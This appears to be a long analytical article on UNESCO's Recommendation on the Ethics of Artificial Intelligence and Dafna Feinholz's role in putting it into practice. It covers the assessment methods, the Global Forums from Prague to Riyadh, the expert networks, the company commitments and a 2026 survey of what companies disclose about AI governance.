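# Dafna Feinholz and the Work of Putting UNESCO's AI Ethics Recommendation into Practice

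## Feinholz's role and her case for non-binding rules

Dafna Feinholz is a bioethics specialist at UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization. She led the preparation of its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, the first worldwide standard on the subject, which UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation is soft law, meaning that governments agreed to its contents but have no legal duty to follow them. UNESCO has since tried to put it into practice through two assessment methods, a series of international conferences, expert networks, agreements with companies and national reports. Feinholz has publicly argued that such a text can be very useful without being binding.

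### Career and part in the drafting

Feinholz holds a doctorate in research psychology from Mexico and a master's degree in bioethics from Madrid, according to an undated biography from the Global Disability Fund. In Mexico she headed the reproductive epidemiology department of the National Institute of Perinatology and was later executive director of the National Commission of Bioethics. She drafted the country's first national guidelines for research ethics committees and promoted the law that established those committees, so she had worked on both guidelines and legislation before she joined UNESCO. She became chief of its section for bioethics and the ethics of science in September 2009.

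She still presented herself as chief of section in slides for the World Intellectual Property Organization in September 2021, two months before the adoption. By July 2025 she had a second, more senior post, introducing herself at a session in Geneva as acting director of UNESCO's Division of Research, Ethics and Inclusion (transcript in Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C10*, 2025). She used the same title in *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (Feinholz, 2026), a set of slides from a 2025 event that went online the following January.

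In Geneva she said she had been "leading the process" of preparing the Recommendation, but experts drafted the text and governments negotiated it. UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, commissioned the text in November 2019. A year later Feinholz described the first stage at a session recorded by the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion body, in *Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020). The Director-General had appointed 24 experts in their individual capacities to write a draft, and an online consultation had then brought in more than 50,000 comments. About 300 participants from 102 member states negotiated the text over two weeks in April and June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021).

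Gabriela Ramos, as Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, headed the sector that included Feinholz's section. She spoke publicly for the Recommendation when it was adopted, and Beijing Normal University's *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议*, a repost of UNESCO's announcement, quotes her. In 2023 she also signed the foreword to one of the two assessment methods. This looks like the usual division of labour in a UN agency, with Ramos answering for the project and Feinholz running the preparation.

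### What the member states agreed to

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is built in three layers. Four values come first:

- human rights and dignity
- a flourishing environment
- diversity and inclusiveness
- peaceful, just and interconnected societies

Ten principles make the values more concrete. They cover proportionality and the avoidance of harm, safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and explainability, accountability, public awareness, and adaptive governance involving many parties. The Recommendation then sets out actions for governments in eleven policy areas, which are ethical impact assessment, governance, data, international cooperation, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy, and health.

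The Recommendation's rules on responsibility for decisions show how its values, principles and policy areas connect. The rules rest on the value of human dignity. Under the principle of human oversight, an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility, and as a rule people should not cede life-and-death decisions to one. Under the policy area on governance, lawmakers should not give AI systems legal personality.

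The drafters chose not to define AI because any definition would have to change as the technology did. Instead, they described a broad class of systems that process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour".

The General Conference recommended that member states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Unlike a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it, a UNESCO recommendation needs no ratification. Governments have a duty to report on their progress but otherwise choose their own steps. Most provisions use the word "should", and some are weaker still. For instance, governments should encourage organisations to "consider adding" an independent AI ethics officer "or some other mechanism".

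### The two assessment methods

Sally Radwan, an adviser to Egypt's minister for AI and one of UNESCO's drafting experts, said at the 2020 session that wording general enough for every government to accept tends to get watered down until it is too vague to use. She added that one target cannot suit both Finland, where almost everyone has finished high school, and Egypt, where by official figures only 70% of 100 million people can read. She proposed assessing each country from its own starting point.

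That became the Readiness Assessment, which examines a country. UNESCO developed it in 2022 with AI experts from all regions, according to ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*. Governments volunteer for the assessment, and UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) sets out how UNESCO and the country divide the work. A steering committee may oversee it. Ukraine's committee has members from ministries, regulators, universities, civil society, companies and international organisations, and validates the main milestones, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*.

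The assessors then use a questionnaire to examine whether existing laws and policies are adequate for AI and whether public servants and institutions have the technical capacity to deal with it. UNESCO's *Chile* (2023), the report on the first country to finish, also covers the cultural, social and human capital that shapes AI there. Consultation follows. TNO's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* describes two workshops held there in 2024 with people from ministries, universities, business and civil society. The process ends with a published report containing policy recommendations, which the government may adopt or decline.

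The Ethical Impact Assessment examines one AI system. In an early flyer, UNESCO aimed it at developers, but UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is meant mainly for officials who buy AI for governments, because procurement is one of the main ways algorithms reach sensitive public services. Companies can also use the assessment.

The buying team starts with scoping questions. It describes the system, its purpose, who will use it and whether those people can opt out or challenge its output. It records whether the supplier built the system for this job or on top of an off-the-shelf model. In the next stage, screening, the team must rule out social scoring and mass surveillance and justify using AI at all. The team also assigns responsibilities and plans how to involve the people the system will affect.

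In the second part, the team answers two kinds of question about each of the Recommendation's principles: whether adequate procedural safeguards are in place, and what good or harm the system might do in its particular setting. Buyers often cannot know how a supplier trained a model, so they can send those questions to bidders and consider the answers when choosing a supplier. The team should start the form at the design stage, continue it through the purchase, and return to it regularly after deployment.

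The result is a completed document and any changes the team decides to make to the design or the contract. UNESCO encourages governments to publish the document but cannot require it. A supplier has no obligations under the Recommendation but does have them under a contract, so an official can make part of this soft law enforceable by writing the answers into the terms of purchase.

UNESCO and its project partner, GobLab UAI, tried the method in Colombia, Peru and Paraguay. Teams usually needed one or two half-day sessions, according to Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI*. In Bogotá, the exercise raised questions about how the city's chatbot, Chatico, handled citizens' data and whether its governance was sufficient. Participants wanted plainer language and a modular form, and UNESCO says it is revising the tool accordingly. The published record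 does not show whether Bogotá changed anything about Chatico.

### The argument for soft law

In Geneva, Feinholz gave several reasons why she thinks non-binding texts work. They stay relevant because UNESCO writes them about the ethical issues behind a technology rather than the technology itself, which changes quickly. Member states and others can adapt them to their own needs while still protecting human rights. When UNESCO pairs them with practical tools, they can also influence national policy and inspire institutional reform.

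The point about ageing is a good argument for general wording, but a treaty can also have general wording, and practical tools can accompany it. At the 2020 session, Jan Kleijssen of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that then had 47 member states, was already hoping for a binding convention of general principles for every use of AI that directly affects human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council opened such a convention for signature in September 2024.

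Adaptability is the reason most clearly specific to soft law. A government with Egypt's budget can accept the whole Recommendation and start where it is able to, without risking a breach. This probably helps explain why 193 states adopted by acclamation a text with firm positions on surveillance and legal personality, within two years of its being commissioned.

Chaichana Mitrpant, who heads Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency, gave the session its working example. He said his officials had found the Recommendation clear but difficult to apply at home. They kept its values and principles and wrote national guidelines around them, an approach he described as "localized, customized, but not compromised". The central bank was drafting its own guideline for banks on that basis.

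Feinholz had made a broader version of the case in May 2024, in her essay *La UNESCO y el marco ético mundial para la IA* for the *Revista de la Universidad de México*. She wrote that ethics is the foundation of regulation, and that ethical frameworks offer answers where regulation does not yet exist or cannot exist. She made the same point in her September 2021 slides, *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*. In her account, soft law comes before legislation rather than replacing it, and remains useful afterwards because, as she put it in Geneva, there will always be dilemmas that the law does not answer.

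The essay also contains her boldest claim for the text, that it had anticipated generative AI and so kept its principles from becoming obsolete. It seems fairer to credit the drafters with writing broadly than with foresight. Their description of AI is wide enough to include a chatbot. Under the text, governments should also make sure that people can tell when they are dealing with an AI system that imitates human characteristics, and should raise awareness of the tendency to treat such systems as human. Both provisions remained relevant after ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a year after the adoption. But OpenAI had already released GPT-3, an earlier text generator, in 2020, while the drafting was under way, and the drafters' examples of what AI produces were prediction and decision-making, with no mention of writing or images.

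Elsewhere in the essay, Feinholz makes the Recommendation sound stricter than it is. She writes that independent ethics officers must oversee AI systems in the private sector, but the member states agreed only to encourage companies to consider the idea.

### Would anybody comply?

Feinholz raised the main objection herself. She said in Geneva that people sometimes think a binding instrument is necessary "because otherwise, nobody will comply". She replied that UNESCO's experience had been different and that non-binding texts are very useful. This does not fully answer the objection, because a government may find a text useful for drafting a strategy and still ignore the parts that are expensive or awkward. Neither durability nor flexibility gives it a reason to follow those parts, and flexibility may even make them easier to ignore.

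Some of the evidence from Feinholz's own panel supported sceptics of non-binding rules. Thailand had drafted an AI bill two years earlier. Fraud victims supported it, developers objected to the cost, and the government decided to wait. The guidelines were used in place of a law, as Feinholz would predict. But for government agencies, Mitrpant said, "we have to use enforcement", meaning a cabinet order, and work on that order was still unfinished.

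Mira Wolf-Bauwens, a philosopher who founded a research group on responsible quantum computing at IBM, described the commercial side. In a year of confidential interviews, colleagues told her they did not want to oversell their machines. She later heard some of the same people assure clients that the machines could already solve the clients' problems. This is one person's account of one company, but it shows how the need to sell can override a sincerely held principle.

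Generative AI is a harder case for Feinholz. Member states had agreed in the Recommendation that developers should broadly test systems with potential risks to human rights before putting them on the market. In her 2023 foreword, Ramos complained that generative AI products had reached the public before anyone gave full assurances of their safety and trustworthiness. The Recommendation covered this situation, but companies released their products anyway. In its defence, it influences companies mainly through their governments, and the United States, where OpenAI is based, was not a member of UNESCO when ChatGPT came out.

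Feinholz wrote in 2024 that more than fifty countries were implementing the Recommendation, but this figure does not show whether non-binding rules work, because a country can begin a Readiness Assessment without changing any rules. Better evidence would be a government changing a law, budget or purchase that an assessment had criticised, preferably to the government's own disadvantage, while comparable countries without an assessment made no such change. Her case would also be stronger if a supplier lost a public contract over its answers to the Ethical Impact Assessment. It would be weaker if governments ignored the recommendations in finished reports for several years, especially if states under the Council of Europe's treaty had acted on the same problems in that time.

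The member states foresaw the need for such evidence. Besides the two assessments, they listed a third method that UNESCO could develop to measure whether AI ethics policies achieve their objectives, before and after they take effect. Ramos's foreword presents only the two assessments as complete.

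## The Global Forums, from Prague to Riyadh

The Global Forum is UNESCO's recurring international conference on the ethics of AI, where people applying the Recommendation in different countries can compare their work. UNESCO has held four so far, in Prague (December 2022), Kranj in Slovenia (February 2024), Bangkok (June 2025) and Riyadh (September 2026).

### What happens at a Forum

UNESCO co-hosts each Forum with a national government, and the European Union has helped pay for them since 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers, officials and regulators attend, along with people from companies, universities, international organisations and civil society. In a brochure on the Recommendation, UNESCO (2023) described the Forum as an annual event at which governments and others could learn from one another, though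 the gaps between Forums have been 14 to 17 months.

A Forum consists mostly of speeches, panels and workshops. Participants do not negotiate the Recommendation, since any change to the text would have to go through the General Conference. UNESCO and the host also make announcements at the Forum. Some produce something outsiders can check later, such as a signed commitment, a publication or a network with named members. Others only express an intention, such as to cooperate more closely, and set no task or deadline, so nobody can show that a government has failed to keep them.

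At the Geneva session in July 2025, Feinholz gave a reason for discussing technology so widely, though she was speaking about UNESCO's work in general, not the Forums. People disagree about what counts as a benefit or a harm because their needs and values differ, she said, so "there is no one unique voice that can answer these questions". She wanted everyone a technology will affect to be at the table, and said UNESCO must also take account of people who do not wish to be part of it. A conference attended largely by officials can only partly meet that standard, and how far it does depends largely on which civil society groups can afford to come and feel free to speak.

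### Prague and Kranj

The Czech Republic hosted the first Forum while it held the six-month rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, where EU governments negotiate laws. That December, in the last month of the Czech presidency, the Council agreed its position on the future AI Act, which is binding. The Czech government was therefore chairing talks on binding rules and also hosting a conference on voluntary ones. This fits Feinholz's view that soft law and legislation complement each other, but the timing does not show that the Forum influenced the Act.

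There was not yet much implementation to discuss. In her message for the 2023 brochure, Ramos wrote that UNESCO was still piloting the assessments, developing its expert networks and working towards the launch of the Observatory. She mentioned the Prague Forum's link to the presidency but no agreement or publication resulting from it, and the Forum's main result seems to have been the start of the series.

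The second Forum, titled "Changing the Landscape of AI Governance", took place on 5 and 6 February 2024 at the Brdo Congress Centre in Kranj. Slovenia's minister of digital transformation, Emilija Stojmenova Duh, hosted it. Digital ministers from several regions discussed the opportunities and difficulties of promoting AI, and parallel sessions covered gender equality, the environment, transparency and discrimination.

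UNESCO's *Promoting the Ethical Principles of the Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists among the primary outcomes an "emphasis on reinforcing national regulatory frameworks and institutions". Participants wanted countries to align their policies with both the Recommendation and the EU's emerging law, but an emphasis does not give countries a deadline. Simona-Mirela Miculescu, then president of the General Conference, went further and proposed embedding shared values and internationally agreed texts in every algorithm, in all languages, including Indigenous ones. She did not explain how developers would do this.

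At the Kranj forum, eight technology companies also signed a pledge on the ethical use of AI, as Arab News' *8 global tech firms commit to ethical AI in collaboration with UNESCO* (2024) reported. UNESCO used the forum to launch the Observatory, its public website on what countries are doing about AI ethics.

### Bangkok

Thailand was the first country in Asia and the Pacific to host the Forum. Three Thai ministries (digital economy, higher education and science, and education) ran it with UNESCO from 24 to 27 June 2025. Its theme was "Ethical Governance of AI in Motion", according to The Day After AI's *UNESCO to Host Global AI Ethics Forum in Bangkok*. Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra opened the Forum with Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, and both spoke of the need to turn the Recommendation into concrete national policies.

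Over 1,200 people from 88 countries took part, including more than 35 ministers, according to ASPBAE, an adult education association for Asia and the South Pacific whose secretary-general attended. The International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), which works under UNESCO's auspices in Ljubljana, later reported more than 2,700 participants from 90 countries. IRCAI did not explain the difference, but its count may include people who followed online.

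The programme had 22 thematic sessions and 11 side events, on subjects from schools and courts to quantum computing. One conclusion ASPBAE drew from the opening discussions was that developers should not design AI to imitate people, because a human appearance misleads users and makes developers less accountable. The Recommendation's disclosure provision is milder because it leaves developers free to build such systems. The Bangkok speakers had identified a possible gap in the text, but their panel discussion did not commit any government to closing it.

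Feinholz spoke about the Forum in Geneva on 10 July, two weeks after it ended. Mitrpant, whose agency had helped to run it, was on her panel, and she called him and his team "the greatest hosts". In the transcript published by Digital Watch, she first puts attendance at more than 100, then corrects herself to 1,000. She said that "the quality and the excellent organization" mattered as well as the numbers and the range of groups represented. She was thanking a colleague rather than assessing the Forum, and she did not mention the networks UNESCO had launched there. Mitrpant's account of adapting the Recommendation in Thailand is a better example of the learning the Forum is meant to encourage, though he gave it in Geneva rather than at the Forum.

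The Forum's clearest written product is the proceedings of its research workshop. UNESCO and IRCAI selected 36 papers from a worldwide call, and UNESCO published the abstracts in January 2026, according to IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026). One track covered technical aspects of AI governance and digital transformation, and the other drew authors from fields such as law, philosophy, public policy and social science. Their topics included the environment, gender equality, cultural diversity, health and ethical impact assessment, all of which appear in the Recommendation.

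Anyone can read the proceedings, so this output is easy to verify. The collection shows that researchers in many fields are working on the Recommendation's subjects. But an abstract rarely has room for the data or methods a reader would need to judge a finding, and the organisers gave awards or honourable mentions to 12 of the 36 papers, so recognition was not very selective. Finding out whether the Recommendation has changed anything would require studies of particular countries over several years.

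### The two networks launched in Bangkok

The Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities is for the public bodies that check whether AI systems follow the rules. According to ASPBAE, UNESCO developed it with national regulators, including the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure. Its members are meant to share knowledge and help one another build the capacity to carry out AI policies.

The network may be the more important of the two for implementation. UNESCO has no inspectors, so wherever a principle from the Recommendation has become law, a national authority has to enforce it. Authorities in different countries will often deal with the same companies and products, and a small regulator could save a lot of work by borrowing a testing method from a larger one. But membership gives a regulator no new legal powers, and the network can do little in countries with no AI law to supervise,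 such as Thailand, which had put its own bill on hold. The early accounts establish that UNESCO founded the network and that the Dutch authority was involved, but they do not include a full list of members or a schedule of work.

The second network, the Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy, is for civil society organisations (CSOs) and academic institutions. Globethics (2025), an ethics organisation and founding member, reported that UNESCO launched it on 26 June during a plenary session, with an initial work plan and an invitation for others to take part. Members are expected to share research, bring regional perspectives into international discussions and help shape standards. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation* describes the aim more broadly as promoting public participation in AI policy. The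 network can contribute to that, but it represents the public only to the extent that its member organisations do.

Globethics was also surveying regional networks of CSOs and universities about why so few of them take part in AI governance. The preliminary results pointed to three barriers:

- a lack of technical expertise and organisational capacity
- little awareness of opportunities to participate, and little access to them
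- too little money

Its executive director, Fadi Daou, concluded that "systemic disempowerment" keeps these groups out more than political resistance or deliberate exclusion does. If he is right, the network could make a difference by training its members and telling them when consultations open. But Globethics did not mention any funding for members in its account of the launch, and an organisation that cannot pay for staff or travel gains little from knowing about a consultation. Daou's conclusion may also fit some countries better than others, because training will not be enough to bring critics into the debate where the government punishes them.

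Both networks were just over a year old when the next Forum opened, and they could naturally have reported on their work there. Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) mentions neither, but a short news item could easily leave them out, so the omission is not evidence that they have been idle. A membership list, a shared inspection method or a joint submission to a government would be a better sign of activity.

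### Riyadh

Saudi Arabia hosted the fourth Forum, the first in an Arab country, from 14 to 17 September 2026 (Okaz, 2026). UNESCO's partners were the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, and the International Centre for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE). The Forum was part of a national Global AI Week, alongside the authority's Global AI Summit, in a year the kingdom had designated its Year of Artificial Intelligence. DevelopmentAid presented the combination as a way to connect discussions on governance with technological innovation. Combining the events also made an ethics conference part of the host's programme for promoting its AI sector.

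About 1,200 people attended, with more than 100 speakers in over 30 sessions and workshops, according to Xinhua's Arabic service (2026). The programme covered governance, training, safety, privacy, bias and the digital divide. At the opening on 15 September, UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, said that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI and called for fairer participation in it. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, spoke of growing concern about the oversight of increasingly capable systems, the energy and water that data centres use, and the future of jobs.

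Abdullah Alghamdi, the president of the Saudi authority, argued that countries should start from common principles and tailor their policies to national priorities and culture. Mitrpant had made much the same case for Thailand. The difficulty is that each government decides for itself when adaptation has gone too far, since UNESCO cannot overrule it. Alghamdi also listed Saudi measures, including a personal data law in 2021, a set of AI ethics principles in 2022 and a national framework for managing AI risks in 2026. Outsiders can check these measures, but they predate the Forum, so they are not results of it.

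The Forum's main public outcome was a joint statement from its organisers, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE. It supported closer international cooperation so that countries develop and deploy AI ethically, safely and sustainably. The Saudi newspaper Al-Yaum (2026) reported the statement on the evening of 15 September, when two days of the programme remained, so the statement cannot sum up what the participants concluded. It expresses the organisers' intentions and does not commit the other governments that attended.

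The research workshop on 14 September may prove more useful, because its theme was the Recommendation's first five years. IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2026* (2026) invited researchers to examine critically how countries had put the text into practice, including through the Readiness Assessment and the Ethical Impact Assessment. The organisers promised peer review, gave priority to papers with evidence, and planned to publish extended abstracts by 31 October. This is closer to what the Recommendation needs than another general discussion of principles. However, the call also praised the "prescience" of the Recommendation's framework, which a critical examination ought to test. The two-person editorial board consisted of IRCAI's chief operating officer and a researcher who had worked on projects aligned with UNESCO's. They may well have chosen papers fairly, but a review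 by people with no ties to UNESCO would carry more weight.

### The choice of Saudi Arabia as host

The Recommendation's provisions on human rights and mass surveillance make the host's record relevant. When Saudi Arabia hosted another UN meeting, the Internet Governance Forum, in 2024, rights groups objected. Computer Weekly reported that they called it hypocritical for the kingdom to host an event with human rights as a main theme while it imprisoned people for decades over social media posts. During preparations for that meeting, Saudi Arabia had commuted one citizen's death sentence to 30 years in prison. The groups' argument, though made about a different meeting, applies at least as strongly to UNESCO's Forum.

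UNESCO's Director-General, Khaled El-Enany, welcomed the kingdom's efforts on ethical AI. He said that no country alone could make governance keep up with innovation, according to Alriyadh Daily's *UNESCO Director-General Values Partnership with Saudi Arabia*. He was not answering the rights groups, but his point could begin a reasonable reply to them. A standard for every member state has to reach governments with poor records on human rights, and UNESCO cannot persuade officials it refuses to meet. The Saudi measures that Alghamdi listed might also give local officials grounds to seek stronger safeguards.

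This is a good argument for inviting Saudi Arabia, but a weaker one for holding the Forum there. A host gains prestige as well as responsibility, and Saudi officials were open about this. Culture Minister Prince Bader bin Abdullah bin Farhan said that hosting reflected the kingdom's "advanced position on the international stage" (Alriyadh Daily, *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia's Global Standing, Culture Minister Says*). An adviser at ICAIRE, one of the organisers, drew a similar conclusion afterwards (Hassan, 2026, *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*). The location also affects who can speak. Feinholz's standard is that everyone affected should take part, which would include Saudis who object to how their government uses technology. They would risk much more by saying so in Riyadh than Czech or Slovenian critics did at home.

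## Expert networks and agreements with companies

Between Forums, UNESCO relies on smaller groups to help put the Recommendation into practice. It has set up two networks of individual experts, Women4Ethical AI and AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, and made agreements with companies, which develop most AI systems. None of these groups can compel anyone to follow the Recommendation, so they are useful only if they lead a government or a company to act differently.

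### Women4Ethical AI

UNESCO launched Women4Ethical AI in the last week of April 2023 with 17 women from universities, civil society, companies and regulatory bodies. Ramos co-chaired it with Alessandra Sala, director of AI and data science at the image company Shutterstock. The members were to share research, collect examples of good practice, and help governments and companies give women an equal part in designing and deploying AI, according to AIwire's *UNESCO Launches Women4Ethical AI Expert Platform* (2023), a reprint of UNESCO's announcement. According to UNESCO, women made up 12% of AI researchers worldwide and 6% of professional software developers. UNESCO did not say who would pay for the platform.

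The platform promotes the Recommendation's policy area on gender. According to the World Economic Forum's summary (2022), governments should set aside public money for gender-related schemes and include a gender action plan in their national digital policies. They should also address pay gaps, encourage women's entrepreneurship, invest in technical education for girls and women, and keep stereotypes out of AI systems. The first two provisions are easy to check by reading a government's budget and digital policy, but it would be much harder to show that a government had kept stereotypes out of AI.

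In her 2024 essay, Feinholz praised the provisions behind the platform, though she did not mention the platform itself. She wrote that no other set of norms on AI deals with gender so forcefully, citing the funding for parity between men and women as an example. She also explained why gender matters in medicine. Heart attack symptoms differ between the sexes, so a program that predicts cardiac arrest in women from men's records will give skewed results.

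The platform's main publication is a 58-page outlook study on AI and gender, which UNESCO (2024) printed for discussion at a conference in Paris on 30 October. The platform members who worked on it included Caitlin Corrigan, director of the IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. The study covers women's participation in AI, the policies that deal with it, and the risks that fall more heavily on women and gender non-conforming people. It includes case studies on health care, work, stereotypes in generative AI, surveillance and gender-based violence, and ends with nine recommendations.

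Their main finding was that most countries had not addressed gender equality in their AI policies, and that those which had were "often only scratching the surface", according to UNESCO's summary, GCED Clearinghouse's *Women4Ethical AI Conference*. The summary does not give the number of countries or the criteria for addressing gender. An often-quoted figure comes from a separate study, published by UN Women in 2025. It found that only 24 of 138 countries, about one in six, referred to gender in their national AI strategies, according to Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI*. Jayathma Wickramanayake, who leads UN Women's work on digital technologies, told UN News (2026) that the bias in AI models was "a real policy gap that was left wide open".

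Two UN bodies therefore reached much the same conclusion within about a year. Most governments had not taken up the Recommendation's provisions on gender, though Feinholz may well be right that these are unusually forceful. Some governments may have written their strategies before 2021, which would partly excuse them. UNESCO intended the study to track progress on the gender provisions, which would require repeating it with the same method. A single study, 18 months after the launch, cannot show whether the platform has had any influence.

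The study was not independent of UNESCO either. Ramos wrote the prologue, and the study presented UNESCO's two assessment methods as starting points for improvement. At the conference, Ramos called for political commitment and "dedicated budgets", and signed a letter of intent with the Adecco Group, a staffing company, on gender equality in the labour market. UNESCO's summary mentions no targets in the letter.

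### AI Ethics Experts Without Borders

The second network advises governments directly, and its funding is better documented. The European Commission agreed to provide €4 million for a package that included the network, the Global Forum and training materials on AI for judges and other court officials, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO and EU are partnering to accelerate the implementation of Recommendations*. Azoulay said the money would help low-income countries by "financing the mobilization of experts and the organization of training", as quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, EU Partner to Expedite Ethical Rule Implementation on Artificial Intelligence*.

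The grant is small for the task. If UNESCO had divided all of it equally among the more than 50 countries then implementing the Recommendation, each would have received less than €80,000, with nothing left for the Forum or the judges. The network can probably afford either short assignments in many countries or long ones in a few.

UNESCO launched the network at the Kranj forum in February 2024. Its members include consultants, academics, civil servants and people from companies, all with experience designing or carrying out AI policy, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*. UNESCO lists more than 70 member states as partners, along with universities including Harvard, the London School of Economics and the University of Ghana. By 2026 the experts came from more than 50 countries, and the University of Ottawa announced that one of its professors,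 Thomas Hervé Mboa Nkoudou, had joined. He researches AI for the common good and countries' control over their own digital systems.

UNESCO describes the help as "on-demand", so a government has to request it. The ITU entry lists a contact at UNESCO, Irakli Khodeli, but no application procedure or criteria for choosing between requests. An expert may then advise on a policy or a draft law, help with a Readiness Assessment or an Ethical Impact Assessment, or train officials, regulators, civil society groups and companies. Experts also contribute to UNESCO's publications. Some of them work in the private sector, so a government taking advice on regulation would need to know who employs its adviser.

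These descriptions cover the services on offer, but none shows what a country requested, what advice it received and what it then decided. At the Geneva session, Mitrpant gave an example of outside experts helping a government, but Thailand had recruited them itself. He said that his agency did not fully understand the risks of AI when it set up a centre to monitor them, so it formed an international panel with legal, business, technical, medical and other expertise. The panel helped his officials understand the risks and develop ways to control them, and the agency published guidance on AI governance and later on generative AI, according to the transcript from Digital Watch.

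Thailand's experience makes the idea behind UNESCO's network plausible. It also suggests that governments without Thailand's staff and contacts need the network most, because they could not easily assemble such a panel themselves. Mitrpant recommended expert networks in general but did not name UNESCO's, and neither did Feinholz. In her essay she credits "redes de expertos" (networks of experts) with helping UNESCO to write the Recommendation in 2020 and 2021, well before UNESCO's network existed.

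### The commitment of February 2024

At Kranj, UNESCO also signed an agreement with eight organisations: Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce, Telefónica, the food technology company INNIT, and GSMA, which represents mobile network operators. OpenAI and Google, which had released two of the best-known chatbots, were not among them. According to *AI Ethics*, UNESCO's press release on the signing, the agreement "compels the companies to fully play their role in guaranteeing human rights".

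The agreement, a two-page letter that Media Rights Agenda has described in detail, consists mostly of statements that the signatories accept, so "compels" is too strong a word for it. They recognise that AI could widen inequality, spread disinformation, enable fraud and violate privacy. They agree that companies share the duty to respect human rights, and that they should look for the harmful effects of their systems and prevent or remedy them "in line with domestic legislation". They call this an ethical minimum. They also accept that testing a product before release is essential, but that companies need to assess risks afterwards too because developers keep changing AI systems.

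The point about testing after release is the most useful part of the letter, because a company could be asked to show its test results from before and after a product went on sale. But the specific promise at the end is only to collaborate with UNESCO in building ethical AI. Media Rights Agenda describes no deadline, required report, inspection or penalty. Because the letter refers to domestic legislation, the duty to remedy harm also depends heavily on where a company operates.

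Le Priol (2024), reporting from Kranj for *La Croix International*, also described the commitment as non-binding. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated systems, told her that voluntary initiatives can collapse when they conflict with financial interests. He pointed to the social network X, which had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation the year before, but thought UNESCO's effort might prove more solid. Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, said it was up to civil society to hold the signatories to account. Civil society groups would have to do this without the power to demand a company's test results.

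An interview soon afterwards suggested that the letter might change little. In UN News' *How to develop ‘ethical AI’ and avoid potential dangers* (2024), the interviewer asked Mary Snapp, a Microsoft vice president, what signing meant in practice. She described the company's office of responsible AI, whose staff include sociologists and anthropologists, and said Microsoft tests AI for weaknesses by prompting it to do harmful things. These are real safeguards, but Microsoft created the office in 2019, two years before the Recommendation. She also said Microsoft wanted to share the same principles with its competitors. A voluntary letter could still help if a common standard makes it harder for rivals to gain an advantage by skipping tests, but those rivals would have to sign it too.

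### The Business Council

The Business Council for Ethics of AI is meant to turn such promises into working methods. Microsoft and Telefónica co-chair the group, which is made up of companies operating in Latin America. UNESCO gave it three tasks: building technical skills in AI ethics, designing and carrying out the Ethical Impact Assessment, and contributing to regulation in the region. Kasia Odrozek, who previously worked at Mozilla and Wikimedia, leads the Council's work inside UNESCO, according to Elisava's *Kasia Odrozek, UNESCO*.

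Mariagrazia Squicciarini, who ran the executive office of UNESCO's social and human sciences sector, explained the reasoning at a May 2024 session recorded by Digital Watch. She said that nobody can steer AI without the businesses that develop most of it, and that companies need different checks from governments because they may have hundreds of products using AI at once. UNESCO was therefore adapting the Ethical Impact Assessment for companies with the Council's help. She named LG and Mastercard as Council members alongside the two co-chairs, so at least four Council companies had also signed the commitment.

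The companies know things that UNESCO does not, such as when in a product's development a team can still change it easily. But they are helping to design a test of their own products and to shape the rules that will govern them. UNESCO could reduce this conflict of interest by publishing the members' proposals and giving outside critics an equal part in the design.

Two years after Squicciarini spoke, UNESCO was describing the Council mainly as a place where companies exchange experience. In a 2026 foreword, Lidia Arthur Brito, then acting in Ramos's former post, called it "a vital platform" but did not mention a finished company version of the assessment. She urged large companies to share their governance tools with smaller ones that cannot afford ethics teams. Feinholz did not discuss the Council or the commitment in her essay or the Geneva session.

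### What companies disclose

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, provides the most substantial evidence from UNESCO's work with business. Brito wrote its foreword. The two organisations developed a free questionnaire based on the Recommendation about how companies use and govern AI. They then gathered data on 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, favouring large employers and industries where AI poses greater risks to workers.

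Only 14 companies engaged directly with the project in its first year. For the rest, a language model read annual reports, policies and websites and filled in an answer only where it found explicit evidence. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample. The results therefore show what companies disclose, and a company with good safeguards it has not published would score badly. A company could also score well for a published policy that has little effect on what its employees do.

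| What companies disclosed | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Adherence to an AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Human rights impact assessments | 7% |
| Ethical impact assessments | 5% |
| An external AI ethics advisory board | 0.8% |

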